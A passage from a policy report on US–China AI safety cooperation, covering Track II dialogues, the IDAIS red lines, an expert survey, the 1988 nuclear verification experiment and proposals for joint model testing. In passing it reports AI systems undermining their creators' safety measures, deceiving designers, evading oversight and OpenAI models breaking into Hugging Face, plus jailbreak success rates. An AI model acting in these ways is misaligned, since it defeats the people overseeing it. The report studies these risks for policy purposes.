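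Joint texts can also become regional. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) in November. Its co-leaders are Zeng Yi, from China, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Cambridge. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei contributed, but no American AI developer did. It recommends that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that the results are comparable, which shared benchmarks already achieve in part. It also finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Many governments would therefore have few incident reports to share, even if they wanted to.

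The people who write these texts may matter more than the wording. Brian Tse of Concordia AI contributed to the 2025 text in Singapore. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), written by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sets out a way to manage the risks of open-weight models. All eight contributors came from those two organisations, so the paper would not appear in any count of international papers. Yet at least one of them had worked through similar questions with people from American laboratories.

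### A joint paper compared with a contest entry

Co-authors usually see much more of each other's thinking than contestants do. They read drafts, argue about which results to trust, and learn which experiments failed. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, four of the six co-authors, from Tsinghua, Williams and Oxford, report contributing equally, which suggests that they did more than exchange finished sections. A contest entry shows only what worked, and often only a score. The 2017 contest report was a partial exception because the teams described some failures, but only after the contest ended.

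A small joint paper also takes longer than a competition. Collaborators may work together for months, while Singapore's second challenge gave participants three hours and Gray Swan's contests ran for a few weeks. In that time, people find out whether a colleague keeps confidences and admits mistakes. Large joint texts offer less of this, because many of their more than 100 contributors may only have commented on a draft and attended a conference.

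The closer contact makes joint papers riskier for the people who write them. American academics who want to work with a colleague in China may have to look into the colleague's military links, consult sanctions lists and check whether export controls cover the subject, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. From 2018 to 2022, the US government also investigated Chinese researchers in the United States through its China Initiative, a heavily criticized effort to reduce foreign interference and intellectual property theft. A joint paper is a permanent public record of who worked with whom, whereas a contest entrant can use a pseudonym and need not have chosen, or even know about, the Chinese or American teams in the same ranking.

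The pseudonym that protects a contestant also brings them little credit outside the contest. A paper carries its authors' names and counts towards jobs and promotions, and a junior researcher can point to it for years. However, readers of a joint paper often cannot tell who did what, and someone who distrusts one country's researchers may give the other side all the credit. A contest score is harder to dismiss this way. When Tsinghua's team won all three tracks in 2017, its entry had no American co-authors whom a sceptic could credit with the result.

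## Unofficial dialogues: participants' accounts and surveys

Former officials, scholars and company researchers use Track II dialogues to discuss questions such as what the Chinese military means by "autonomous", or how Beijing might react if an American AI system damaged a Chinese power grid. An American official could not learn the answers from a contest ranking or a joint paper. Concordia AI counts 12 of these dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who surveyed experts on the subject in 2026.

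The dialogues are private, so most public accounts come from people who organise or attend them. These people probably describe the procedure reliably, but they have an interest in showing that the dialogues achieve something.

### How a Track II dialogue works

Typically, a think tank or university in each country chooses its own participants and agrees an agenda with the other, and private foundations fund the dialogue. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which is based partly on research about earlier dialogues, recommends that organisers find non-partisan funders and a venue on fairly good terms with both sides, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Participants from other countries can make the meeting feel less like a contest between two rivals. If the discussion reaches deadlock, smaller working groups may find a position that everyone can accept. Organisers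 also have to decide how many people to invite back, because newcomers widen the network while repeated meetings build stronger relationships.

Many dialogues follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Organisers may also keep some or all of the participants' names secret. Afterwards they can publish a readout, a short summary of the discussion. Guest and colleagues think that if a readout shows developers in each country that experts in the other take the risks seriously, those developers have less reason to skip precautions for fear that their rivals will.

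The two delegations usually differ. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average, which may limit what they can say and affect how others interpret it. Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons. But government connections can also help a Chinese participant take an idea to officials at home.

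American participants have a harder time reaching policymakers. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by the international relations graduate Yaqi Li, argues that these participants and the experts who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate professional circles. Private funding lets the talks continue when the presidency changes hands, but it also means that nobody in government has to read the results.

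Officials who read what unofficial dialogues produce can use as much or as little of it as they like. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, calls this deniability one of the format's strengths. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says officials have little time to develop ideas through a hundred hours of discussion and rely on outsiders to do it.

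### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic.

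Their main subject is the military use of AI. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, reports that the two teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under human oversight and comply with international law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. They also agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

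Seven months later, Biden and Xi announced almost the same principle on nuclear weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the dialogue with helping to prepare the first official AI talks, which took place in Geneva during those seven months. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and that the two governments had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, the dialogue may only have shown each side that the other already held this view, which would still have been useful.

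Something similar may have happened in 2026. In June, Sun Chenghao of CISS proposed extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons, and suggested that Track II participants start by working out which ones. In November, Bessent described a presidential understanding on military AI that goes in the same direction. There is no public evidence that either government took the idea from Sun or the dialogue. Track II's influence is very difficult to trace because the talks are deniable, which is also why they attract governments.

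Ryan Hass, who takes part for Brookings, recalls meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden advances. He and Edelman attribute the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust.

### Two glossaries instead of one

The dialogue's best-known product is a pair of glossaries. A speaker at a Brookings (2025) event recalled that participants had found early on that they could not understand each other's positions precisely without knowing how each side used its terms. The two teams agreed on a list of entries, and each wrote its own definitions, drawing on its government's publications where possible. They did not try to agree on common wording, which might have hidden their differences.

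Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American definitions, and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) contains the first Chinese ones. One difference is that the Chinese text divides weapons into offensive and defensive, while the American text divides them into lethal and non-lethal. A proposal to keep AI out of "offensive weapons" would therefore use a Chinese category that the American glossary lacks.

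In February 2025, the teams turned to the risks of AI. They proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Two of the American definitions show why such work matters:

- A risk counts as catastrophic if the event would do lasting harm to 20% or more of a country's people, or would immediately put half or more of its infrastructure or livable environment out of use. An attack that killed ten million Americans and did no other lasting damage would fall well short, since 20% of the US population is nearly 70 million people.
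- Loss of control is a situation in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. This definition has no minimum level of harm, so it could cover an agent that ignored its operators for ten minutes on an isolated test computer.

If the two governments used these terms in their new incident channel without discussing them, they could disagree badly about when to call. But the American team stresses that its definitions are unofficial and that government policy will supersede them. Li adds that there is no mechanism for passing the definitions to NIST, which writes American technical standards.

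### IDAIS: red lines and deception

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together mainly scientists and aim to produce public statements. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, runs the series. The Berggruen Institute, which helps fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, was also a partner in the Venice meeting, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

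The Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced the best-known text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
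- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

They also wanted governments to register the most powerful models and the largest training runs, and called on developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" probably made the text easier to sign, but they make it hard to apply. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they came close to the fourth line and may have crossed it. The statement does not specify how large a loss counts as serious, and the signatories did not appoint anyone to decide.

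Later statements tried to make the red lines enforceable. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists in Venice proposed that developers demonstrate to their own country's authorities that a system will not cross them, and that governments make market access depend on compliance. The July 2025 statement from Shanghai concerned deception. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They called for safety evaluations and red teaming before release, monitoring afterwards, and red lines that outsiders could verify.

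According to IDAIS, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads in Beijing, and the officials reportedly responded with enthusiasm. They met officials and executives again in Shanghai. The organisers' history mentions policymakers in Venice but no comparable meeting with officials in Washington. Judging by public accounts, IDAIS seems to have had better access to the Chinese government than to the American one.

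The lists of signatories give some evidence of lasting contact. Of the 24 people who signed in Beijing, 12 signed again in Shanghai 16 months later, including Zhang, Russell and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. Two of the 12 ran organisations behind the series, and a signature doesn't prove that someone attended. Even so, there was much more continuity than in Singapore's red-teaming challenges, where none of the Chinese participants returned. Company participation has been less consistent. People from the Chinese developers Zhipu and ByteDance signed in Beijing, but nobody from an American AI developer did. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next two statements.

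### Finding topics that both sides can discuss

Both series depend on choosing subjects that participants can discuss without reopening old quarrels or giving away secrets. To find such subjects for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 published American and Chinese documents, including government policies and companies' own rules. They identified risks that worried both sides and remedies that both favoured, then set aside anything too sensitive or too closely linked to existing disputes.

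They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Both sides worried about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, wanted many kinds of organisations to help govern AI, and saw ways AI could improve safety. These are good topics for a first meeting, but they are very general. A document records what a government or company is willing to say in public, and two governments can both endorse "reliability" while planning to test for different things.

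*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a conversation could do harm by revealing secrets. One is proliferation, in which participants spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems. The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which they reveal how advanced their country's dangerous systems are when their government wants to keep this secret. A participant might do this deliberately, to build trust, or by accident. Just describing which research a company is funding may reveal what it can already do.

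It is less clear whether disclosure also makes an AI race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models. In the older one, knowing more about rivals' progress increases the danger, but in the newer one it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Guest and Williams therefore regard the direct security risks as the stronger reason for caution.

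Participants still find plenty to discuss. They can compare how their countries regulate AI and how companies organise red teaming, discuss which risks need an international agreement, and outline how an accident or misuse might lead to a catastrophe. Some technical subjects are also fairly safe to discuss, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally or testing for abilities that would help it escape oversight. Methods that make a model more useful in general are riskier to discuss.

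This is more permissive than Bucknall and colleagues' view of evaluations, partly because Guest and Williams look at individual topics instead of whole research areas. They leave out the danger that foreign agents might target attendees, and do not weigh a topic's risks against its benefits. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has since suggested two firmer limits for US–China talks: neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology.

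### What thirteen experts considered feasible

Kimmel surveyed 13 people on which topics would be workable in real diplomacy, and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the September 2026 summit. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on Track II dialogues or AI safety. The respondents rated twelve topics, some of them from Siddiqui and colleagues' work, from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that an official dialogue would make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

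Both groups generally considered cooperation valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials gave cooperation a better than 50% chance on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent.

Four topics had the best combination of feasibility and value:

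- reducing the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel explains the first three by noting that experts can discuss them technically and that the governments' interests mostly coincide. These three are also more specific and more dangerous than much of what Siddiqui and colleagues found in the documents. That is a reason for optimism about dialogue, but it is less encouraging for open contests, which are poorly suited to weapons-related material.

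Thirteen people cannot establish much. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of one point. The standard error of the difference between the groups' averages is then

√(1/7 + 1/6) ≈ 0.56 points,

so on a single topic the averages would have to differ by about 1.1 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. That is more than a quarter of the distance from 1 to 5. The pattern across nearly all twelve topics is somewhat stronger evidence, but the same people rated every topic, and one or two habitual optimists could have raised a whole group's scores.

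The formula also assumes a random sample, but Kimmel found the former officials through personal connections and the Track II group through connections and referrals. None of the former officials were Chinese, though progress depends just as much on Chinese officials. The survey is best read as a record of what some experienced people think.

The split between the groups is still plausible. The former officials had watched talks collapse, while the Track II participants had chosen to spend their time on dialogue, and these experiences could have biased the two groups in opposite directions.

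### The case against talking, and some replies

Sceptics of US–China dialogue can point to a discouraging record. China suspended several official dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. When the United States discovered a Chinese spy balloon over its territory in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to use a crisis telephone link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015, the two governments promised not to hack for trade secrets with the intent of helping their companies. Kimmel considers that promise unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

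These were official arrangements, but the sceptics' reasoning applies to unofficial ones too. Long discussions can delay action, which suits whichever side prefers the status quo. Both governments may also want a dialogue mainly to look responsible or to have something to include in a summit statement.

MacCarthy and Schonander address the worry about delay by proposing to keep bargaining out of the talks. Officials and technical experts would regularly compare testing methods and safeguards, and neither government would wait for the other before acting. Each side could then improve its own safety even if the talks stalled. Either government could still use the talks as an excuse to put off regulation, so the proposal would work only if both kept acting.

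Others argue that talks are useful even if they produce no agreement. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that AI talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But China would also learn about the United States, so this argument is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the Americans have more to hide.

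Shared words with different meanings are a harder problem. In July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that such words can refer to protecting users, or to protecting a country's own technology industry and security from foreign threats. The parallel glossaries help somewhat by putting different meanings side by side. But the American one defines "AI controllability" only in the technical sense, as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output, so an American who relied on it could still misread Xi.

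Kimmel accepts many of the sceptics' complaints but not their conclusion. Trade officials can deal with export controls elsewhere, and the two governments will never agree about censorship. But both governments still want to prevent some dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons.

Attending is also risky. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may accuse participants of improper dealings with an adversary, or that officials may see a dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy. Either reaction could weaken the influence of the people in each country who care most about safety.

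### Dialogues compared with contests

Dialogues let participants discuss intentions, which competition scores don't measure. Xiao Qian, who represents Tsinghua in the talks with Brookings, worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A competition might measure how often such a system malfunctions, but to learn how the other government would interpret the malfunction, experts have to talk with people who know its officials.

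Few people take part in unofficial dialogues. The Brookings–Tsinghua delegations have included nearly 40 experts, according to Li, and 32 people signed the Shanghai statement. Gray Swan's 2025 contest, by comparison, attracted almost 2,000 entrants. Organisers choose dialogue participants for their knowledge and contacts, so 40 of them may have more influence on policy than 2,000 contestants. Contests, however, are open to people who are unlikely to be invited to a dialogue, such as a talented graduate student in Hangzhou without contacts.

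Claims made in a dialogue are also difficult to check. If a participant says that a Chinese company tests every model for deception before release, the Americans in the room can't inspect the tests, and confidentiality may prevent them from naming the participant when they ask others about the claim. Repeated meetings discourage lying somewhat, because someone who misleads the group has to face it again. They offer little protection when a participant is sincere but misinformed. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting asks whether trust should rest on unproven goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception harder and more damaging to the deceiver. Dong is a researcher at CISS, so this preference for proof exists on the Chinese side too.

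A contest with a hidden test set is one such mechanism, and it could complement dialogues. The signatories in Beijing called for red teaming and automated evaluation to make their red lines testable. Participants in a dialogue could agree on what counts as deception, and a contest organiser could then give AI agents tasks in which they could mislead their supervisors, and count how often they do. Guest and Williams consider tests for abilities that help AI evade oversight fairly safe to share, so deception may be the easiest red line to start with.

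## Joint testing exercises: past cases and US–China proposals

Two governments can have their own experts run a test together instead of leaving it to a contest organiser. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. They set off one nuclear bomb in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, and teams from both countries measured both explosions.

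### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union had not ratified it, though both said they were observing it, and they disagreed about how to verify compliance. The Soviet Union preferred seismology, which estimates an explosion's size from the tremors that reach distant stations. The Reagan administration considered this too inaccurate and wanted to use CORRTEX, in which inspectors lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The blast crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortens indicates the explosion's power.

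Seismic estimates of a test's size could be seriously wrong. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates explosions in cooler ground. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the example of an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska that the formula estimated at 300 kilotons. An American review panel accepted in 1977 that estimates of Soviet tests needed correcting, but it cautiously chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested. During the 1980s, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

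To settle the matter, each side had to reveal information it had always kept secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that they exchanged the yields of five past explosions each, along with seismic data and rock cores from their test sites. Forty-five Soviet specialists worked at the Nevada site, and an American team drilled its own hole at Semipalatinsk.

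Both sides protected their bomb designs. Their 105-page agreement allowed unrestricted searches of personal belongings. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed. The State Department kept the three from returning, and the experiment went ahead. For later inspections, the two governments agreed that the host would supply a device to block any signal unrelated to the size of the explosion, and the visitors would install it in each cable while the host watched. Neither side could touch the device unless the other was watching.

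The Nevada explosion produced an awkward result. CORRTEX put it at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismologists put it at 140, as planned. The Soviet news agency TASS enjoyed reporting that the Americans' favourite method had caught them in a "violation". But the United States had already said that CORRTEX was accurate only to within a factor of 1.3, so an explosion of 140 kilotons could be expected to give a reading anywhere between

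140 / 1.3 ≈ 108 and 140 × 1.3 = 182 kilotons.

The chief American negotiator said neither side had a problem with the result. The known margin of error probably helped keep the result from leading to an accusation.

After the second explosion, on 14 September, the White House announced that the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators then returned to Geneva and agreed on rules that used both methods. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990 to the experiment's success.

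Van der Vink and Paine are more critical, arguing that American officials promoted CORRTEX partly to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX requires preparation at a known site, so it cannot detect secret tests, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismology would be about as accurate. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was running its own seismic experiments with Soviet scientists, so he was not neutral. But a former Pentagon official described the same delaying tactic soon after leaving office. A joint test can therefore build confidence in one agreement while giving officials a reason to put off a more ambitious one.

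The US government also refused to release the yields of the Soviet explosions, although Soviet officials had reportedly agreed to their publication. Outside scientists therefore could not use the figures to check either government's claims.

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Soviet veterans later wrote that the experiment had led to contacts among thousands of scientists. These ties were not enough to protect official cooperation when relations worsened. Both governments sent delegations to Nevada for the 25th anniversary in 2013, but neither marked the 30th, according to the center's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

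### Two allies test OpenAI's o1

An AI model's skill at hacking is harder to measure than a bomb's yield. Yield is a single physical quantity that two instruments can measure independently. The result of a hacking test depends on which tasks the testers choose and how much help they give the model, so even close allies can come to different conclusions.

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested OpenAI's o1 shortly before its release in December 2024. They ran separate tests on cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development, then gave OpenAI their findings before the release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* compares o1 with the best of several earlier models:

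| Subject | Tester | Tasks | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | US | 40 public tasks | 45% | 35% |
| Cyberattacks | UK | "Apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47, of which 32 were private | 36% | 46% |
| AI development | US | Public tasks in improving AI models | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | Private tasks | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | Private tasks | 57% | 58% |

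On cyberattack tasks, o1 beat every earlier model in the American test but lost to at least one in the British test. In the American test, o1 completed 18 tasks and the best earlier model completed 14, and NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error. The two institutes also used different tasks, so their results could differ without either having made a mistake. But if the two governments had been rivals, each could have quoted the result that suited it.

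The scores also depended on the testers' work. The version of o1 they received had trouble using software tools, so both institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Less skilful testers would probably have rated the model as less capable.

UK AISI did not publish its biology findings, while US AISI's biology results showed o1 to be generally comparable to earlier models. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) has separate chapters for the British methods and results on software. NIST describes a similar division of labour in an earlier test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI says the institutes later worked more closely together, for instance in joint red teaming of the safeguards meant to stop people from using its products to make biological weapons.

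### The network of safety institutes

A larger group of friendly governments has tested models together since November 2024, when they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced in December 2025 that the network had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (*Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026).

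In the network's second exercise, institutes divided up a test that none of them could have done well alone. Singapore led it with Japan and Britain, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The testers examined two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu. A language model judged the answers, and people at each institute then checked both the answers and the judgments in their own languages.

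The organisers wanted to know whether an automated judge is reliable enough to replace people. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends that testers first try different judging models and vary the wording and language of the judge's instructions. This would matter in a US–China test because a judge that worked well in English might miss a harmful answer in Chinese.

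The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) lists participants from every current member except the United States. A government can evidently belong to such a network without taking part in every test.

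China is not a member of the network, and MacCarthy and Schonander regret its exclusion. The network's second exercise included Mandarin and Cantonese, so its members are developing ways to test models in Chinese without a Chinese institute taking part. Singapore has invited Chinese teams to its own red-teaming challenges.

If China did join, it would be hard to say who should represent it. The closest Chinese equivalent to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of Chinese institutions that includes Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. Its members have the technical skill, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that Beijing has not clearly authorized any institution to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

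### Proposals to share methods

Most proposals for US–China red teaming would have the two countries discuss how they test models rather than test a model together. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, *Foreign Affairs*, April 2026) gives the most detailed version. It proposes that the two countries compare how they set up red-teaming experiments, how they use language models in place of human attackers, and how they test agents that write code or browse the web. Neither side would reveal the specific tactics that make a model misbehave.

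Their article extends the same principle to laboratory studies, in which people with different levels of training attempt a procedure with and without an AI system's help. The two countries could discuss how to secure such a laboratory and which harmless procedures can stand in for dangerous ones. They could also compare safeguards that work outside the model, such as content filters, but not those that require access to its inner workings.

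*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, Carnegie Endowment, May 2026) repeats the suggestion that talks begin with the structure of red teams. It adds that the US government should consult AI companies so that officials do not give away secrets by accident, and it rejects any deal that would loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures. Writing for Brookings in July, MacCarthy and Schonander support Knight and Singer's proposal but would keep access to American models off the agenda.

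The distinction between structure and tactics is sensible, but it may leave fairly little to exchange. Shanghai AI Lab already uses Britain's free testing software and publishes its methods, as do several American developers. An exchange would be more useful if it covered what people seldom publish, such as security mistakes in a laboratory or tests that gave misleading results. A general account of those failures could help the other side without including any working attacks.

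Chinese scholars have suggested similar exchanges. Cai Cuihong's proposal of 14 May, which includes evaluation methods and red teaming, makes reciprocity its first principle, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Reciprocity matters here because Knight and Singer argue that Chinese models are less safe by relying on American government research, which found that common methods of getting round safeguards worked 94% of the time on a DeepSeek model and 8% of the time on comparable American ones. A Chinese institute that doubted this finding could ask to see the test, and might reasonably want to run its own on the American models.

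### Proposals to test together

Fewer people have proposed joint testing. In November 2025, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a general case in *China Daily* for joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, but he did not propose a design for a test. According to ITIF, he thought the two countries could work together without adopting the same laws, much as the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated on nuclear safety.

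Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed "joint or parallel scenario exercises" in May 2026. In such an exercise, officials might work through how they would respond if an AI agent shut down a port, without using a real model. They would learn how the other side makes decisions, but not how a real agent behaves.

None of these proposals specifies who would choose the test questions or what would happen if the two sides got different answers. These details determine whether a joint test is possible, and they took up much of the 105 pages in 1988.

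### An illustration: one open-weight model, one harmless risk

In a hypothetical exercise, an American institute and a Chinese one meet in Singapore to test whether a French open-weight model, working as a customer-service assistant, will give one customer's address to another. They chose a French model so that neither side would be defending its own country's product. All the customers are fictional.

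Each institute writes 300 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. It can then reject up to 50 of the other's tasks without giving a reason, which lets it remove insulting or sensitive ones. The Singaporean host draws 200 of each institute's remaining tasks at random. Neither institute can therefore choose which of its tasks are used, and each has either written or had the chance to reject every one of the final 400.

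The two teams download the model separately and compare cryptographic fingerprints of the files to confirm they have the same version. They agree on the model's instructions and settings. Each team then runs all 400 tasks on its own computers in Singapore and keeps a complete log. A program records a failure whenever a reply contains another customer's address. Two people, one from each institute, read any reply in which the assistant seems to have given the address in different words.

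Before they start, both institutes promise to publish the tasks, settings, replies and results, whatever the outcome. The French developer sees the report two weeks before publication but can't change it.

They also agree in advance on how large a difference needs explaining. Suppose the American team counts 48 failures (12%) and the Chinese team 60 (15%). If the two results came from separate random samples, the standard error of the difference between them would be

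√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The institutes decide to ignore differences of less than twice that, about 5 points, and so accept these results as consistent. This is a generous allowance, because both teams used the same tasks and only the model's randomness should separate them. A few trial runs would let them set a narrower one.

If the Chinese team had counted 80 failures (20%), the teams would need to explain the 8-point gap. They would compare their logs for the tasks where they disagreed and probably find that one of them had set something up differently. The host would then rerun those tasks with both setups. If the institutes still disagreed, they would publish both figures and their reasons.

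The exercise would show each institute how carefully the other works and whether it keeps its promise to publish an embarrassing number. It would also give them a tested procedure to use on a more important question. The finding about the French model would itself be of modest value, and either institute could have tested the model alone. The Nevada explosion was similar, since its only purpose was to try out the measuring methods.

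### The same exercise with a closed model and a cyber risk

Most of the procedure would not work if the institutes next wanted to test whether an American company's closed model can break into a power company's network.

The institutes cannot download the model, so they need the company's permission to use it, and the US government could block that permission. In June 2026, it used export controls to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Even with permission, the institutes would have no model files to compare, so they would have to trust the company to give both teams the same version and not to change its filters between runs.

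Choosing the tasks would be even harder. UK AISI wrote 32 of its 47 cyber tasks privately, and a US executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark. Asia Society explains that the benchmark's thresholds could reveal information about American cyber operations. Neither institute could let the other read such tasks and reject some. They could use public tasks instead, but the company might have trained its model on them.

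Running the tasks would expose the methods each team uses to get the model's best performance, and complete logs would contain the tactics that Knight and Singer want to keep secret. The Chinese team's tasks would also pass through the American company's computers. Moving the exercise to Singapore wouldn't prevent this, and a host that held both teams' logs would be an attractive target for spies.

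The institutes could not safely publish a working attack until someone had fixed the flaw it exploited. They also could not compare logs, so they would have no good way to settle a dispute. If the Americans reported a success rate of 20% and the Chinese 45%, Beijing might suspect the Americans of understating the danger of their own product, and Washington might worry that the Chinese had found out how to draw more capability out of the product.

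Closed models and cyber risks cause different problems for joint testing. If the model is closed but the test materials are safe to share, the main obstacles are getting access and knowing which version is being tested. A willing company can do much to remove both. Anthropic's Claude, for example, was among the models in Singapore's first red-teaming challenge, which included a Chinese team. When the two sides test an open-weight model for a cyber risk, they have the same model file but still can't share the best tasks, the logs or the successful attacks.

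The institutes could instead test their own countries' models separately and exchange general descriptions of their methods. This fits the parallel approach that MacCarthy and Schonander favour, and it would probably be safe. But each government would have to take the other's word for the results.

Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be easier for the two governments to discuss than cyberattacks, since neither wants other states or terrorists to acquire such weapons. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for such risks since April 2024. It runs the tests in a Top Secret environment, so it could perhaps discuss its procedures with Chinese experts but could not invite them to watch.

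### Cost, approval and depth compared with a contest

The comparison below is a rough judgement based on these cases and on the contests of 2024–2026.

| | Open contest | Joint test of an open-weight model for a harmless risk | Joint test of a closed model for a cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Prizes, a website and judges | Several months of expert time, and travel | The same, plus secure computers and staff with security clearance |
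| Approval needed | Usually the organiser and any companies supplying models | Both institutes, the host and probably both governments | The company, security agencies and senior officials on both sides |
| People testing | Dozens to thousands | Perhaps a dozen | Probably fewer |
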